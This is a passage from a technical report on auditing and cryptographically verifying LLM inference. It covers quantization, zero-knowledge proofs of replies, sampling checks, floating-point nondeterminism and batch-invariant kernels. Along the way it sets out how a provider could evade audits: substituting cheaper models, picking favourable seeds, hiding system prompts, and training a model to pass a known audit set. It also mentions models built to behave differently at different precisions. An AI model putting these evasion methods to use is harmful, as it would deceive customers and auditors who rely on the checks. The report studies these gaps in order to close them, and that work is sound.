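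A smaller test could easily miss it. An evaluator who sees no harmful replies to 300 requests can rule out only rates above about 1%, and the original model's rate in this example was already 1%. The evaluator should also count refusals of harmless requests, since a converted model could otherwise pass by refusing more requests of every kind. To test for bias, the evaluator can use pairs of prompts that differ only in a detail such as a person's name, and check whether conversion changes the difference between the replies.

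Errors can also build up when a model makes a series of decisions. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen report that an 8-bit version of an aircraft collision-avoidance network can produce flight paths more than 13 miles from the original's. Similarly, when a language model uses tools, one different action changes the inputs to every later step. Its safety tests should therefore cover whole tasks as well as single replies.

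A developer can deliberately make a model that behaves well at one precision and badly at another.

### Passing an audit on known questions

Auditing exactly the right model still isn't enough if the provider knows the questions in advance. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that prove a hidden model's accuracy or fairness on an audit dataset. In a typical scheme, the provider commits to its model, proves that the model passes the audit, and later proves that its replies come from the same model.

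Luck and colleagues showed that a provider who sees the audit dataset before committing can prepare training data so that the model passes the audit but fails elsewhere. In one experiment, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on new data from the same distribution. The proofs were valid, and the audited model was the one deployed. Simple statistical comparisons of the training and audit data didn't expose the attack. They examined nine recent certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable.

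Their remedy is to test on data that is independent of the model and its training data. This requires the provider to commit to a model before the auditor draws fresh questions. Reusing questions is risky once the provider has learned a substantial part of the question set.

The provider of a quantized model should commit to the converted weights, scales and tables before the auditor draws the questions. If it commits only to the BF16 checkpoint, it can still see the questions first and then pick whichever of many conversions scores best on them.

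### Which results to rerun

| Result for the published checkpoint | Use for a version at another precision |
|---|---|
| Records of the training data and method | Still valid, because conversion doesn't change how the developer trained the checkpoint |
| Robustness certificate | Verify the new arithmetic, unless the certified margin exceeds a proven limit on the conversion error |
| Fairness audit | Rerun, unless few people in any group are close enough to the threshold to matter |
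| Refusals, harmful replies and bias in a language model | Rerun with the real chat template, system prompt and sampling settings |
| Evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability | Rerun, even if the new version is less accurate overall |

The last row is cautious because a converted model can succeed where the original failed, even though conversion usually makes a model slightly worse on average. For example, the integer version of Qwen3-32B solved 31 arithmetic problems that the original got wrong.

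The auditor should run these tests on the system that answers customers. If a provider serves the integer function bit for bit, one set of results covers both the proven function and the replies. If it proves the integer function but serves an FP8 version, tests of the integer function are only weak evidence about the FP8 replies, so the FP8 version needs its own tests. A provider that sends some requests to each version needs results for both.

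## Checking that the proof covers the reply the user received

The customer does not need the extra tests of the FP8 version if they can establish that each reply is what the proven function would have produced. A proof establishes this when its statement contains the customer's prompt and the complete reply they received.

Suppose a proof shows that a 300-token reply is exactly what the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B outputs for a given prompt. The provider may have produced the text another way. Many providers, for example, speed up generation by having a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks together. This makes no difference to the customer, because the integer version would have given the same reply, and its test results therefore apply to that reply.

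The provider can't save money by producing the reply elsewhere either, because it still has to run the integer function over the whole text to build the proof. Song likewise says that, in his system, reconstructing a valid computation afterwards takes at least as much compute as honest inference.

The serving gap exists when the proof is about a separate run whose output the user never received. It also exists when the proof covers only one token of the reply, when it checks the tokens by a rule that other models could pass, or when the provider chooses which requests to prove.

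### What the statement has to contain

Sable's statement includes a nonce, a random number from the client. Leaving out any part of the statement would let the provider cheat.

| Part of the statement | What a provider could do without it |
|---|---|
| The full prompt, including the system prompt and earlier turns | Add a hidden instruction or drop part of a long conversation |
| Every output token | Prove the opening and write the rest with another model |
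| The stopping rule and maximum length | Cut the reply short |
| The temperature and sampling seed | Generate many replies and send the one it prefers |
| The client's nonce | Work out the seed in advance or return a cached reply |

**Prompt.** Providers often put a system prompt in front of the customer's text. Solberg requires the customer to receive the whole token sequence, which rules out secret system prompts. If the prompt has a hidden prefix, the proof is of a different statement and the verifier rejects it. Song's system allows secret system prompts because the model_id commits the provider to the hidden text. The customer knows that this text hasn't changed since the commitment, but not what it is.

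Hidden reasoning causes a similar problem. If a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and the provider shows only the 100-token answer, the answer is only part of the function's output. A Sable proof would have to disclose the reasoning, while Song's design covers it without revealing it. Neither design can show that text from an external tool, such as a search engine, is true.

The prover has the finished reply, so it can process the prompt and reply in a single pass and check that each reply token is the correct next token given the text before it. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 200-token reply, the pass covers 1,199 positions, because the last reply token is never an input to the model. DeepProve, the system from Gailly and colleagues, also certifies the finished sequence. It proves about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3.

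Sable requires a reply to end at its first stop token or, if there is none, at the maximum length. Without this rule, a provider could cut a valid reply short at any point and still prove it. For example, it could shorten "The drug is safe only in small doses" to "The drug is safe".

**Sampling.** A provider that could try different seeds could look for a reply it liked. If a certain kind of reply has a 1% chance of appearing, 300 seeds give a 95% chance of finding one, since 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95. Sable computes the seed as

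r = SHA256("seed", nonce, weight commitment, SHA256(prompt), policy),

where SHA256 is a standard hash function, so each request has only one seed. But the prompt is part of the formula. A provider that could still edit its system prompt after seeing the nonce could change a date or add a space and get a new seed. The customer should therefore know the exact system prompt before sending the nonce.

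Finally, the customer has to convert the proven tokens back into text and compare it with the reply that arrived.

### One token or the whole reply

FlashProve's default proof covers much less than Sable's. This comparison uses Solberg's account of both systems:

| | Sable | FlashProve, default | FlashProve, optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens checked | All | One | All |
| Test | Exact output of the integer function | Highest-scoring next token | Looser than highest-scoring |
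| Sampling | Checked against the seed | Not checked | Not checked |
| Reply cut short | Rejected | Verifies as a shorter text | Verifies as a shorter reply |
| Longest text in the tests | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 1,024 tokens |

The default proof takes a window of 1,024 tokens and shows which token the integer function ranks highest as the next one. Suppose the window contains a 900-token prompt and the first 124 tokens of a reply. The proof checks only the token after these 1,024, so a different model could have written the first 124 tokens of the reply. If the text so far ends in "the United States of", almost any model would pass by predicting "America".

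Ticong reports that Anthropic's researchers also tested checking every token of a reply and found no measurable difference in speed. This is plausible because the model computes scores at every position anyway. However, replies from ordinary floating-point software fail an exact check, as all 192 stored replies did in Anthropic's comparison.

### Serving BF16 and proving integers

An honest provider might answer customers with the BF16 version of Qwen2.5-32B but use Sable's integer version for its proofs. On Wikipedia text, the two versions choose the same greedy token at 86.3% of positions. If a customer picks one position at random and asks for a proof that the integer version would choose the token they received there, the provider fails about 14% of the time.

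A single failed check is therefore weak evidence of cheating, but the customer can compare failure rates over many checks. Suppose a provider substitutes a much smaller model that matches the integer function at 75% of positions. That provider would fail 25% of checks, and about 130 independent checks would be enough to distinguish it from an honest one, with a 5% chance of flagging an honest provider and a 5% chance of missing the substitution.

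A closer substitute is much harder to detect. Solberg didn't measure how often the FP8 version matches the integer one, but suppose the rate is 85.5%. Distinguishing that from BF16's 86.3% would take about 20,000 checks. The customer would also have to know the honest rate on its own prompts to within a fraction of a percentage point. This rate varies with the text, so one measured on Wikipedia text wouldn't be good enough.

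### Why a looser test admits other models

The provider could ask for a test that its BF16 replies would usually pass, such as a minimum number of matching tokens. In a 200-token reply, 86.3% agreement gives about 173 matches on average. If matches were independent, the standard deviation would be about 5, so nearly every honest reply would meet a minimum of 158.

Under the same limit, someone who starts from the integer function's own reply could replace up to 42 of the 200 tokens and still pass. The check evaluates each token given the text before it, so a replacement doesn't automatically make later tokens fail. A substitute model with 85% agreement would average 170 matches and also pass almost every time.

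The check could also accept any token whose logit is close enough to the highest one. In Solberg's exam tests, conversion typically changed the margin between the two best answers by about 2. To allow for occasional larger errors, the check might accept logits up to 6 below the highest. A token at that limit is about 400 (e^6) times less likely than the best one, so the check would accept many tokens that the model would hardly ever choose.

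One such token can reverse an answer. Suppose a customer asks whether a drug is safe to take with alcohol, and the integer function gives "No" a probability of 99% and "Yes" 0.5%. "Yes" is about 200 times less likely, but that is a gap of only 5.3, so "Yes" passes. The model would then probably explain why the answer is yes, and the rest of the reply would pass too.

Tighter limits let through fewer substitutes but reject more honest replies. The trade-off is poor here because the integer and BF16 versions differ so much. Song's approach checks the floating-point computation itself and leaves the serving software unchanged, so it need not allow for this difference.

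### Proving a random sample of replies

If the provider serves the integer function, every honest reply passes the exact test, and a customer can learn a lot from proofs of a small random sample. Let f be the share of replies that the provider substitutes and q the share that the customer selects for proof. The chance that n replies go by without the customer catching a substitution is

(1 − fq)^n.

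With f = 10% and q = 1%, this is 0.999^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3,000. The customer would ask for about 30 proofs in that time.

| Share of replies substituted | Replies for a 95% chance of catching one | Proofs requested |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 600 | 6 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 30 |
| 1% | 30,000 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 300,000 | 3,000 |

The number of proofs matters more than the share of replies they cover. A customer who had 10% of replies proved would reach the same 95% after only 300 replies, but would still need about 30 proofs.

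The calculation assumes that the provider can't predict which replies the customer will select for proof. A provider that knows in advance can run the right model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest. If the provider selects the replies, every proof can be valid even though most replies came from the cheaper model. The customer should therefore select replies only after receiving them, so every request needs a nonce from the start, even if its reply is never proved. The provider doesn't need to save activations, because it can recompute them exactly from the prompt and the reply.

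The provider should also sign each prompt and reply on delivery. The signature stops the provider from later claiming that it sent a different reply, but it doesn't show which model wrote the reply.

A missing proof has to count as a failure. If the contract excused missing proofs for up to 10% of replies as technical faults, a provider could substitute 10% of its replies and withhold the proofs for those. If the provider can tell which customers never request proofs, other customers' checks don't protect them.

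Random checks are effective against routine cost-cutting but offer little protection against a single targeted change. Help Net Security mentions the risk that someone with access to the inference server could tamper with the tokens. If an attacker alters one important reply, a 1% sample has a 99% chance of missing it. A customer who depends on a particular answer should have it proved before acting on it.

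### Refusals and prompts without a valid output

No proof system can force a provider to answer. At a positive temperature, the provider can work out the reply as soon as it has the nonce, refuse the request if it dislikes the result, and wait for the customer to try again with a new nonce. To ensure the customer receives a particular reply that has a 20% chance of appearing, the provider would have to refuse four out of five attempts on average. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals per prompt, or send nonces only after the server has committed to answering.

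With greedy decoding, the server gains nothing from this trick, because each prompt has only one correct reply. It can even return a cached reply with its old proof, which Solberg considers harmless.

A provider may also have a legitimate reason to refuse, because Sable's integer function can be undefined on some inputs. In the search described earlier, Solberg found no such inputs among 3,464 ordinary test sequences, so the rate for similar text is probably below 0.09% (by the rule of three, 3/3,464). He set the range of the SiLU input 25% above the largest value he had seen, which leaves some room for unusual prompts.

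The contract should specify what happens if a prompt has no defined output. The provider could return an error and let an auditor confirm it by running the function, though the customer can't do this for a closed model. Alternatively, the provider could answer with the BF16 version and label the reply as unproved. The provider shouldn't be able to switch versions silently.

Refusals can also leak information about a closed model. If a provider serves floating-point replies and proves them with an integer function, whether a proof succeeds depends on hidden activations. Song argues that any failure rate above zero for these proofs lets an attacker tell hidden models or prompts apart after enough requests. He therefore aims for at most one failure in about a million honest replies.

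### What it costs to serve and prove the same function

Serving the integer function slows some parts of inference and speeds up others. In Solberg's serving test of Qwen2.5-32B, described earlier, each reply had 512 tokens and the three versions ran at these speeds:

| Version | Tokens per second, one request | Tokens per second, 32 requests | Seconds until all 32 have a first token |
|---|---|---|---|
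| Integer (Sable) | 27.5 | 428.5 | 38.8 |
| FP8 | 25.3 | 542.0 | 14.6 |
| BF16 | 21.0 | 269.7 | 23.2 |

The speeds in the table cover only generation after the first token. With one request, reading the weights from memory takes most of the time, so the integer version is about as fast as FP8. With 32 requests, the integer version generates tokens at 79% of FP8's speed because its exact attention and other integer steps take longer.

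The integer version slows down most compared with FP8 during prefill, the stage that processes the prompts. Prefill takes 2.7 times as long because Solberg's software handles only two prompts at a time, while the standard serving program uses larger batches. Better software might narrow this gap.

Over the whole run, the integer version still produced about 9% more tokens per second than BF16. A provider that now serves BF16 on this GPU could switch without losing throughput, although its customers would wait longer for the first token. The comparison somewhat favors the integer version because BF16 was short of memory in this test, a limit that a larger GPU would remove.

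Proving is far more expensive than serving:

| Model | Text proved | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s |
| | Four texts of 4,096 tokens | 253 s |
| | 16,384 tokens | 398 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 tokens | 121.8 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 tokens | 84.7 s |

Proving one long text takes 57% more time than proving four short ones with the same total length, because the computation in attention grows with the square of the length. Proving several texts together saves time, but the verifier sees all the prompts and replies. A provider therefore can't combine requests from different customers unless the verifier is an auditor entitled to see them.

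Solberg reports that proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as inference, and that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. In his serving test with 32 requests, each used about 2.4 seconds of GPU time. A provider that proved every such reply would need roughly 40 proving GPUs for each GPU serving customers. Proving a random 1% of replies would add about 40% to its computing costs. The 30 proofs in the earlier example would cost about $1.92.

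The proofs are also large. One for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B takes up 134.8 MiB, so the 30 proofs would total about 4 GB. Sizes across the three models range from 106 to 477 MiB, and checking one proof takes 19 to 56 seconds on a single processor core. Solberg considers such proofs acceptable for an auditor but impractical to attach to every reply.

FlashProve's 18.78 MB proofs are much smaller, and they hide the weights. Its prover processes batches of 24 windows, each 1,024 tokens long, at about 111 tokens per second, so a batch takes 221 seconds, or about 9 seconds per window. The 58.8 seconds that *Maverick* reports for one request is presumably the time without batching. FlashProve's weight commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches before the provider needs a new one, while Sable's has no such limit.

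### Letting the customer check the matrix products

*Maverick* describes a way to check a reply from an open model. The server does the large matrix multiplications, and the customer's computer verifies them and does the rest of the computation, including attention, normalization and the activation functions. The server does almost no extra work because it doesn't generate a proof.

The customer needs to check that y = Mx, where M is a public weight matrix, x is the input and y is the server's answer. In a standard method, the customer picks a random row of numbers r and tests whether (rM)x = ry. A wrong y will almost certainly fail this test. But computing rM takes as much work as computing Mx, so the method saves the customer no work.

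Setting most entries of r to zero reduces the work, but the test then covers only a few entries of y. If one of y's 16,384 entries is wrong and r has 100 nonzero entries, the customer has only a 0.6% chance of catching the error.

An error-correcting code solves this by spreading a single error over many positions. Suppose the code turns any error into differences in at least 10% of the encoded positions. A check of 100 random positions then has a 0.9^100 chance, or about 1 in 38,000, of missing every difference, and repeating the check lowers that chance. The encoded version of M doesn't depend on the prompt, so someone can compute it once in advance, and anyone can verify it because M and the code are public.

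In the mode that only checks correctness, the server runs the whole model and streams the matrix products to the customer's computer. That computer repeats the remaining steps and verifies the products, either after each token or all at once at the end. It computes the reply's tokens from verified numbers, so the check covers the reply the customer receives.

This method also requires quantized arithmetic, because the check works on integers modulo a 31-bit prime. Both sides have to use the same integer weights and inputs. Between multiplications, the customer's computer returns to floating point and then quantizes the next input. The accuracy loss is much smaller than Sable's. Perplexity on WikiText-2 changed by at most 0.04% for two Qwen models and by 0.2% for Llama 4. If the server used another format for the products, its answers would fail the check. Because the check is exact, it would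 also fail if the two computers rounded an input differently, so their floating-point steps have to lead to the same integers.

The preprint reports tests on a laptop and on a desktop with a 16 GB GPU, both using a 1 Gb/s connection. With the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4, which neither could run on its own, the laptop generated 7 to 15 tokens per second and the desktop 24 to 33. With Qwen3-32B, they were 81 to 270 times faster than when running the model locally, but the local runs were extremely slow because the model didn't fit in memory. The laptop took almost an hour to generate a 128-token reply locally.

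The network becomes the main bottleneck. Based on the dimensions of Qwen3-32B, the products for one token contain about 4.6 million numbers, or 18 MB uncompressed. A 1 Gb/s connection could carry the products for only about seven tokens per second. The server therefore compresses its results, and the desktop reduces the traffic further by processing the prompt on its own GPU.

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol that lets the customer verify the result without adding to the servers' work. The protocol uses two servers and hides the prompt from both, as long as they don't cooperate. The customer checks the result with information that the model's owner publishes alongside the weights. For Llama 2-70B, the customer needs 179 MB of storage, compared with the 140 GB required to run the model locally.

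Both methods need public weights, so a provider with a closed model can't use them without giving the model away.

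## Why honest floating-point runs differ, and what an exact proof of one costs

A provider with a closed model could instead try to prove the floating-point run that produced the reply. An exact proof of that run would close the serving gap, and also the conversion gap if the run used the published checkpoint. But a proof needs a precisely defined correct result, and two honest runs of the same model on the same prompt can give different results.

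### Why the order of a sum matters

As the accumulator example showed, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256 in BF16. The exact sum, 257, lies halfway between the representable values 256 and 258, and the usual rule breaks such ties in favor of the value whose last binary digit is 0. Therefore

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256, but

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258.

Every step follows the rounding rule, so neither answer is a mistake.

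GPUs usually add BF16 products in 32-bit totals, whose possible values just above 256 are only about 0.00003 apart. Changing the order of addition then makes a much smaller difference than it would with BF16 totals, but the difference can grow again when the GPU rounds the total to BF16 to store it. For example, 256.99997 rounds to 256, while 257.00003 rounds to 258.

These differences pass through the remaining layers and slightly change the logits. Usually the same token still ranks first, but when two tokens nearly tie, their order can change. Suppose the software stores logits in BF16, which has steps of 0.125 between 16 and 32. In one run "Yes" scores 20.07 and "No" scores 20.05. They round to 20.125 and 20.0, so greedy decoding picks "Yes". In another run "Yes" scores 20.06, so both round to 20.0 and the software may pick "No". The two runs then continue from different text.

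Even rare changes matter in a long reply. If each token had a 0.1% chance of changing, a 1,000-token reply would come out the same only 37% of the time. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page from a company that sells code-editing models, mentions 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs.

### What changes the order

A GPU kernel cuts a long sum into pieces, different parts of the chip add up the pieces, and the kernel combines the subtotals. Cankaya (2026), in the preprint *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, separates two levels at which the order of addition is determined. At the lower level, the chip's design determines the order. On NVIDIA's A100, for example, the units that multiply matrices add eight products to a running total at a time. Above that level, software determines the order, and how it cuts up the sum depends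 partly on the shape of the matrices.

That shape depends on how many requests the server is handling. During generation, each request in a batch usually contributes one row to the matrix of activations. When there are only a few rows, the software may split each sum among more processors to keep the chip busy. A customer's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

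In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified this as the main cause of varying replies. Willison (2025) quotes its conclusion that server load, and therefore batch size, varies unpredictably. The same happens on CPUs and Google's TPUs.

Cankaya tested which changes affect the results:

| Change | Effect on the numbers |
|---|---|
| Another card of the same GPU model | None |
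| A different GPU model | Different results |
| Whole layers spread over 1, 2 or 4 GPUs | None |
| Each layer's matrices split among a different number of GPUs | Different results |
| NVIDIA's CUDA software, version 12.8 to 12.9, on an A100 | None |
| CUDA 11.8 to 12.1 on an A100 | Activations between layers changed by 1–5% |
| Batch size while processing the prompt | Different results for short prompts, none above about 4,000 tokens |
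| Batch size during generation | Usually different results, though some neighbouring sizes agreed |
| The text of other requests in the batch | None |

Splitting a matrix among GPUs can change the result because each GPU adds up part of a sum and the system then combines the parts. Placing whole layers on different GPUs only requires copying finished numbers between them.

Changing the number format had the largest effect, followed by the attention software and then the GPU model, while batch size mattered less. This ranking is somewhat encouraging for checks that accept small deviations, because honest variation in load changes the numbers less than switching to another precision does.

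### When another user's data changes the scale

The last row of the table doesn't hold for every server. *Leak Your Data Across the Batch* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) describes serving software that computes a single quantization scale for all the activations in a batch, so the largest activation sets the scale for every request in the batch.

For example, suppose one user's largest activation is 1.27. With 8-bit integers, the scale is 0.01, and an activation of 0.337 becomes 34, which represents 0.34. If another request in the batch contains an activation of 12.7, the shared scale rises to 0.1, and the first user's 0.337 becomes 3, which represents 0.3. FP8 usually loses less precision here because each number has its own exponent, but a new scale still changes the rounding.

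vLLM computes a shared scale by default when it quantizes a model to FP8 while loading it. ONNX Runtime and PyTorch, two general machine-learning libraries, also default to shared scales in their dynamic quantization tools. SGLang, another serving program, offers them as an option. Most language-model software uses a separate scale for each token in its INT8 modes, which removes the dependence on other users. Sable's per-token scales have the same benefit.

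Cankaya tested FP8 and INT8 models and never saw another request's text affect the result, presumably because those setups used separate or fixed scales. With a shared scale, reproducing a reply exactly requires the scale at every step. The provider could record it, but an auditor couldn't confirm it without the other users' activations.

### Predicting every bit on another machine

Floating-point inference can have an exact result to prove, but the prompt and the weights alone don't determine it. Cankaya's experiments show that the result is usually a function of a longer list of inputs.

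Cankaya ran unmodified versions of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used model library, without special reproducibility settings. The tests included Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models in formats from BF16 to INT4. To compare runs during generation, Cankaya fed each run the same tokens, so that an early difference in one token couldn't affect later ones. Repeated runs almost always matched in every bit when the conditions in the table stayed the same.

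The exceptions came from atomic additions, in which each part of the chip adds its subtotal to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The order of arrival depends on details such as memory traffic and temperature, so it changes from run to run. Cankaya traced the variation to kernels that unpack certain integer-quantized weights. The same copy of Qwen3-8B gave varying results with one such kernel and stable results with another.

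Communication between GPUs can also cause variation. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, found that one fast method of summing results across the GPUs in a machine stopped being reproducible for messages above 128 MB. In a model with 5,120 BF16 activations per token, 128 MB covers about 13,000 tokens, so the problem could affect long prompts but not ordinary generation.

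Cankaya then wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts a GPU's results by imitating every rounding step. For an A100's matrix unit, for example, it aligns the products to their largest exponent, drops the bits outside a 26-bit window, and adds the results as integers. NVIDIA's chips also approximate exponentials in their own way, so the program uses a 4 GB table of the chip's output for every 32-bit input. A separate catalogue lists which kernel NVIDIA's library uses for each matrix shape.

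The program reproduced Qwen3-4B's feed-forward block bit for bit on the A100, L40, L40S and H100 GPUs. For an attention block with 4,000 tokens, all 71 million compared values matched. Most tests covered single blocks, but Cankaya also checked a pass through all 36 layers. The program doesn't yet handle models that use only part of their weights for each token, or some proprietary kernels that NVIDIA's newer chips occasionally use for short inputs.

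To reproduce a run, a checker needs a record of:

- the GPU model;
- the exact weights in the format the provider deployed;
- how the provider divided the model among GPUs, for the prompt stage and for generation;
- all software versions and any custom kernels;
- the batch size at every step.

If the server mixes new prompts with ongoing replies in one batch, the record must also include the length and stage of each request. The batch size adds one number per step, so keeping the record creates very little overhead for the provider.

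The emulator is much slower than a GPU, but a checker only needs to rerun a sample. Cankaya considers rerunning 3,200 requests a day, averaging 6,000 tokens each, for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. As with randomly sampled proofs, a sample of that size has a 96% chance of catching a provider that misreports 0.1% of its runs. The arithmetic alone would occupy about three server processors, and Cankaya expects imitating the rounding to multiply that by at least ten. These figures are calculated rather than measured in a working audit.

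Emulation also requires the checker to have the weights and the prompts. The provider of a closed model can use emulation to convince an auditor it trusts with the weights, but the auditor gets no certificate that a customer could verify independently.

### Kernels that give the same result in any batch

A provider can also remove the dependence on batch size by using kernels that split and combine each sum the same way at every batch size. *CoRun* (2026) calls a kernel batch-invariant if a request gets the same output regardless of which other requests are in its batch and where it sits among them. Thinking Machines published such kernels in September 2025. They replace the standard kernels for normalization, matrix products and attention, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which also describes how SGLang built on them.

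This is slower because the best way to divide the work depends on the batch. According to a forum summary titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a task in the original tests took 42 seconds instead of 26. The slowdowns were larger in some later tests. In *LLM-42* (2026), throughput fell by 56% on a server handling 11 requests when only one of them needed a reproducible reply, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels.

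In November 2026, the reproducible modes of the main serving programs were still slower than the standard settings. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, tested the modes in vLLM and SGLang on Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, each spread over several GPUs. The modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per output token as the standard settings. *BlockLock* (2026) reports that vLLM's mode more than doubled the time on two smaller Qwen3 models.

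Both preprints also propose methods with less overhead. Xin and colleagues observe that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the variation comes from the rules for choosing among them. Their system fixes the few values in those rules that depend on the batch, and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard settings. *BlockLock* keeps the batch at a fixed shape, which adds 5.4% to 6.9% overhead. *CoRun* also uses fixed shapes and pads incomplete batches.

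If these results hold up in production, a provider could ensure that each prompt has only one correct floating-point result, with modest overhead. The contract would need to specify the GPU type, the software version and how the provider divides the model among GPUs, though the last could be omitted if the kernels also fix the order of operations across GPUs. Customers would still need evidence that the provider had computed the correct result.

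### What a proof of one addition has to check

A zero-knowledge proof could supply that evidence without revealing the weights. To prove floating-point arithmetic exactly, the prover has to justify each step that the chip carries out. Consider 255 + 2.5 in BF16, which stores each number as an eight-digit binary integer times a power of two:

255 = 255 × 2^0 and 2.5 = 160 × 2^(−6).

1. **Exponents.** The proof checks that both numbers are in valid form and that their exponents differ by 6.
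2. **Alignment.** It expresses both in the same unit, 2^(−6). The first becomes 255 × 64 = 16,320, and the sum is 16,320 + 160 = 16,480.
3. **Normalization.** The integer part of the result has to lie between 128 and 255. The proof checks that dividing by 2^7 is the right choice, since 16,480/128 = 128.75.
4. **Rounding.** It checks that 129 is the nearest integer to 128.75. The new exponent is −6 + 7 = 1, so the answer is 129 × 2 = 258, although the exact sum is 257.5.

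The proof also needs rules for rounding ties, zeros, infinities and subnormal numbers. Because the shifts depend on the data, the equations have to allow for every possible shift.

An integer dot product is much easier to prove. Sable adds up thousands of products exactly and rounds once at the end. If a floating-point program rounds after every addition, a sum of 5,120 products needs about 5,120 sets of these checks.

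Floating-point rounding also rules out a common shortcut, the random test (rM)x = ry from the previous section, which verifies a matrix product without repeating it. The test requires exact arithmetic, but in floating point the two sides of the equation involve different sums, rounded in different orders, so an honest result can fail. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues conclude that an exact check must currently cover every multiplication separately. They regard a version of the test that tolerates rounding as an open problem.

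### ZIP and double precision

*Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (Riasi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ZIP, a proof system for double-precision arithmetic. Double precision is a 64-bit format from IEEE 754, the main standard for floating-point numbers, with 11 bits for the exponent and 52 for the fraction. ZIP proves the matrix products with an earlier technique for floating-point circuits and adds a new method for functions such as GeLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU.

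The server computes GeLU in full double precision and uses that value in the rest of the model. For the proof, it also evaluates a simple polynomial that approximates the function near the input. The proof shows that the two values differ by at most a small relative error. A table of 70 entries is enough for GeLU, and this method makes the equations for such functions up to a thousand times smaller than earlier methods did. But the proof doesn't establish the exact value of these functions, because another value within the permitted error would also pass.

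Providers don't normally serve language models in double precision. The weights of Qwen2.5-32B would take 260 GB, four times as much as in BF16. Double precision can represent every BF16 weight exactly, so a double-precision version could stay very close to the published checkpoint. But it would round activations differently from a BF16 server and sometimes choose a different token. ZIP could therefore narrow the conversion gap without closing the serving gap. Riasi and colleagues tested ZIP on small datasets of handwritten digits, faces and film reviews.

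### The cost for a language model

Yoon and colleagues used the same technique for floating-point circuits in the estimate given earlier. They estimated that proving one block would take 33.87 hours in floating point, more than 1,200 times as long as the 95.46 seconds in integers. Both figures cover one input token and the seven weight matrices in one of Qwen2.5-14B's 48 blocks. The integer proof used DeepProve with 16-bit numbers. Proving all 48 blocks in floating point would take about 67 days for a single token.

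Yoon and colleagues measured the integer time but extrapolated the floating-point time. In floating point, they proved only eight output columns of each matrix, because a full matrix would have taken too much computation, and scaled the time up in proportion to the width. For a matrix with 5,120 output columns, eight columns took 19.0 seconds, so they multiplied by 640 and got 12,159 seconds.

The ratio depends heavily on this extrapolation. At eight columns, the floating-point proof was only 17 to 31 times slower than the integer proof. The gap widens at 5,120 columns because the integer proof took less than 11 times as long as it did at eight, while the extrapolation assumes that the floating-point proof takes 640 times as long. That assumption is reasonable for a method that checks every operation separately, but any fixed overhead in the small test would make the estimate too high. The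 estimate also leaves out attention, normalization and the activation functions, which would add to the total.

Memory is another obstacle. Even with eight columns, the floating-point proofs needed 15 to 41 GiB, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 GiB for integers.

The two proofs differ in method as well as arithmetic, so better engineering could reduce the gap. The integer time isn't the best available either, since Sable's GPU prover takes about as long to cover 4,096 tokens and all 64 layers of a model more than twice as large.

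### A proposed machine with BF16 operations

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a faster design based on a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves that an ordinary program ran correctly. Such machines usually emulate floating-point arithmetic in software, which takes roughly 1,000 machine steps per multiplication and addition. Their design adds built-in BF16 and 32-bit floating-point operations. One multiplication and addition would need about 90 equations, and a 32-bit exponential, division or square root would need 200 to 250.

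Nobody has built this machine. The figure of 90 is an estimate with a range of 50 to 150, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working proof of concept to take about 36 months. They designed it to audit model training, and they consider the difference between integer and GPU arithmetic acceptable for inference. That may be true if only average accuracy matters, but not if a provider has to prove the exact reply it sent.

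The design also checks only a sample of the results. The GPU runs the computation, the provider commits to the intermediate values, and an auditor verifies 4,605 random entries from each matrix. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that the auditor misses all of them is below 10^(−20). But the auditor would miss a single wrong entry in a matrix of 33 million more than 99.9% of the time, and one altered logit can change a reply. Even with sampling, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one training step of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost around $14,000.

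The built-in operations would also have to match the chip. The estimate of 90 equations is for a GPU that adds one product at a time and rounds each total to the nearest value. Cankaya's emulator shows that an A100 adds eight products at once and cuts off the extra digits, so an honest A100 run could fail the check. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that each type of GPU currently needs its own hand-built version, and they list automating this as an open problem.

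## Accepting computations that stay within a rounding tolerance

A checker doesn't have to reproduce a chip's exact rounding if it accepts any result close enough to the exact one. The deviation it allows is the rounding tolerance. Suppose honest runs make errors of at most h, and a forbidden quantization makes errors of at least f. The tolerance τ then has to satisfy

h ≤ τ < f.

A smaller τ makes some honest providers fail the check, while a larger one lets a provider quantize the model and still pass. If h is larger than f, no tolerance can separate honest providers from those that quantize based on a single value, so the checker has to combine evidence from many values.

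It is hard to set a tolerance for final logits because they contain the rounding differences of every layer. The differences are much smaller if the checker tests one operation at a time, using the inputs from the provider's run.

### The error in one dot product

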